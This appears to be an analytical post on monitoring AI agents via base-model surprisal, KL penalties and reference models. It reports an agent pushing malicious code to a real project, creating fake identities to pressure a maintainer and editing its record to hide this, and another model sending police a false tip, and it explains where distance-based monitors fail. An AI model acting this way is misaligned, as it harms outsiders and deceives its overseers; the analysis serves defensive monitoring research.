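Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate of the misaligned choice from 45% to 31%, so that text had made the choice more common. Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% could partly reflect a small model's confusion, but confusion alone wouldn't explain the drop.

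This is the closest available evidence on how likely harm is under a base model, but the task differs from what an agent does. The models saw both options and answered with a single letter. An action that a model picks 45% of the time from a list of two might have a tiny probability if the model had to come up with it and write it out. A literature search found no study that used a base model to score the exact text of an agent's harmful actions.

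### Fake accounts and a false tip

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The task was to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public products. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

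In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) quotes Mythos 5 telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Many people have written similar things in online arguments, some from fake accounts. With the dispute in its context, a base model would probably predict the protest easily. The decision to approach a real project may have been harder to predict, because the task was about a simulated network. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used,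 so those agents began with an earlier agent's bad step in their context.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the scenario, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Poor excuses are common in human text too, so scoring the reasoning might not have helped.

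The other incident was much smaller. Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This happened on July 18, while the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as instructed, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a police tip form. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report at length.

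The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police treated the tip as spam and didn't investigate it. A witness would write nearly every phrase in the tip, and in the same context those words have the same surprisal whether they are true or false, so we can't tell from their likelihood that nobody saw anything.

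The surprisal scores for both incidents are unknown. People do both of these things, so low scores are plausible, but only a measurement could show where in each episode surprisal under a base model would be high.

### Does a KL penalty restrain plans?

Contributors to AI safety forums disagree about how much staying close to a good base model protects against harmful behaviour. Some think it prevents bizarre solutions, which were common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s and seem rarer in language models. A standard example is a system told to get someone's grandmother out of a burning building that blows the building up because that removes her fastest. A model that starts from human text is unlikely to try this. Others reply that the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps the sentences natural but doesn't constrain the plan, so a series of well-written paragraphs can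 still lead to a blatant reward hack.

The penalty covers plans, because the log-ratio of an episode includes every choice in it, but a plan can add so little to the log-ratio that the penalty barely discourages it. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, that $\beta=0.001$, and that the base model would adopt a certain cheating plan in one episode out of 1,000. An agent that always adopts the plan, and otherwise writes as the base model would, has a log-ratio of 6.9 nats and loses 0.007 in reward. An agent that instead wrote 2,000 tokens of gibberish at 5 nats each would lose 10, which is ten times the reward for success.

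By the same arithmetic, a plan that the base model would adopt once in ten billion episodes has a log-ratio of 23 nats and loses only 0.023 in reward. So the penalty wouldn't stop the exploding building either, if training ever found it. We are protected mostly because RL learns only from what the model tries, and a model that starts from human text almost never tries this. That doesn't protect us from a cheat that people commonly write about, or from a strange plan that training can reach through small changes that each increase the reward.

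One forum contributor suggests that KL budgets may work against random drift but not against an optimiser, because every safe policy could have an unsafe one nearby that is dangerous in only a small part of its behaviour. An alarm that measures distance from the base model over whole episodes has the same weakness.

### When the reference is untrustworthy or weak

Some people also worry that the base model might itself be scheming, though Marks and colleagues note that most people regard a pretrained model as having no goals. Even without goals, a reference model can be untrustworthy if it has learned that harm is common in some situation. The guarantees for capped log-ratios limit harm only to a multiple of the reference model's own rate, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this rate can depend on which stories were in the training data.

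A base model may also be much less capable than people. Tice and colleagues' models couldn't do long agent tasks with tools. If the reference model is that weak, expert work could look very surprising and clumsy fraud quite normal.

An operator could try to fix this by telling the reference model that the transcript comes from an honest, careful worker. Suppose this lowers the share of dishonest characters in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%.

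| Bad step | Surprisal, 1% dishonest | Surprisal, 0.1% dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.1 nats | 6.5 nats |
| Second | 0.9 nats | 1.8 nats |
| Third | 0.7 nats | 0.7 nats |

The description adds 2.3 nats (ln 10) in total and can't add more, however long the misconduct lasts. By the third step, the agent's own behaviour outweighs it. Repeating the description before every action might help, but an honest witness would also write the words in Haiku's tip.

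Tice and colleagues tried a similar description on their models after fine-tuning. On the situations in the documents, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 35% of the time without any description, 41% when told it was an AI assistant, and 34% when told it was a helpful, honest and harmless one. For Llama-2 7B, the rate fell from 44% without a description to 19% with the helpful, honest and harmless one. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and an operator would have to measure it on the chosen reference model.

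Training the reference on vetted conduct looks more promising. Tice and colleagues added half a billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI at the very end of training, which reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 0.9%. The effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover, but the documents barely changed the models' general personality scores and didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

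A monitor could compare an action's probability under two models like these, one trained at the end on documents about misbehaving AI and the other on documents about well-behaved AI. The score would be the log of the first probability divided by the second. If the rates in the table were probabilities for a single choice, the misaligned option would score ln(0.735/0.009), or 4.4 nats. A random file name would score about zero, because neither set of documents would help to predict it. This method would therefore avoid many of the false alarms that harmless novelty causes in an ordinary distance monitor. Nobody seems to have tried it on agents, and someone would first have to describe the bad behaviour.

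Collecting vetted examples of conduct in real agent work is also harder than generating documents. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed using a reference model trained to imitate human experts. A critic objected that this model would need a continuing supply of human work and would be a bottleneck once agents became more capable than those experts.

### Scoring plans and outcomes

A monitor can also ignore wording and check what the agent is trying to do or has changed. The alarm that worked in AISI's test was of this kind. On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun on July 25, and AISI says that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

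Comparing the agents' actions would also have singled out Mythos 5. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while all the other models together did so in 1 of 79 runs, which contained two such actions. But AISI found these cases by scanning and reading the transcripts after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

Outcomes don't always look unusual, either. Haiku's tip was a short message in a web form, which is a normal thing to send, and it was harmful because it was false. A rule against sending anything to outsiders during a test would have stopped both incidents without measuring surprise, but it would be useless for an agent whose job is to write to customers. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
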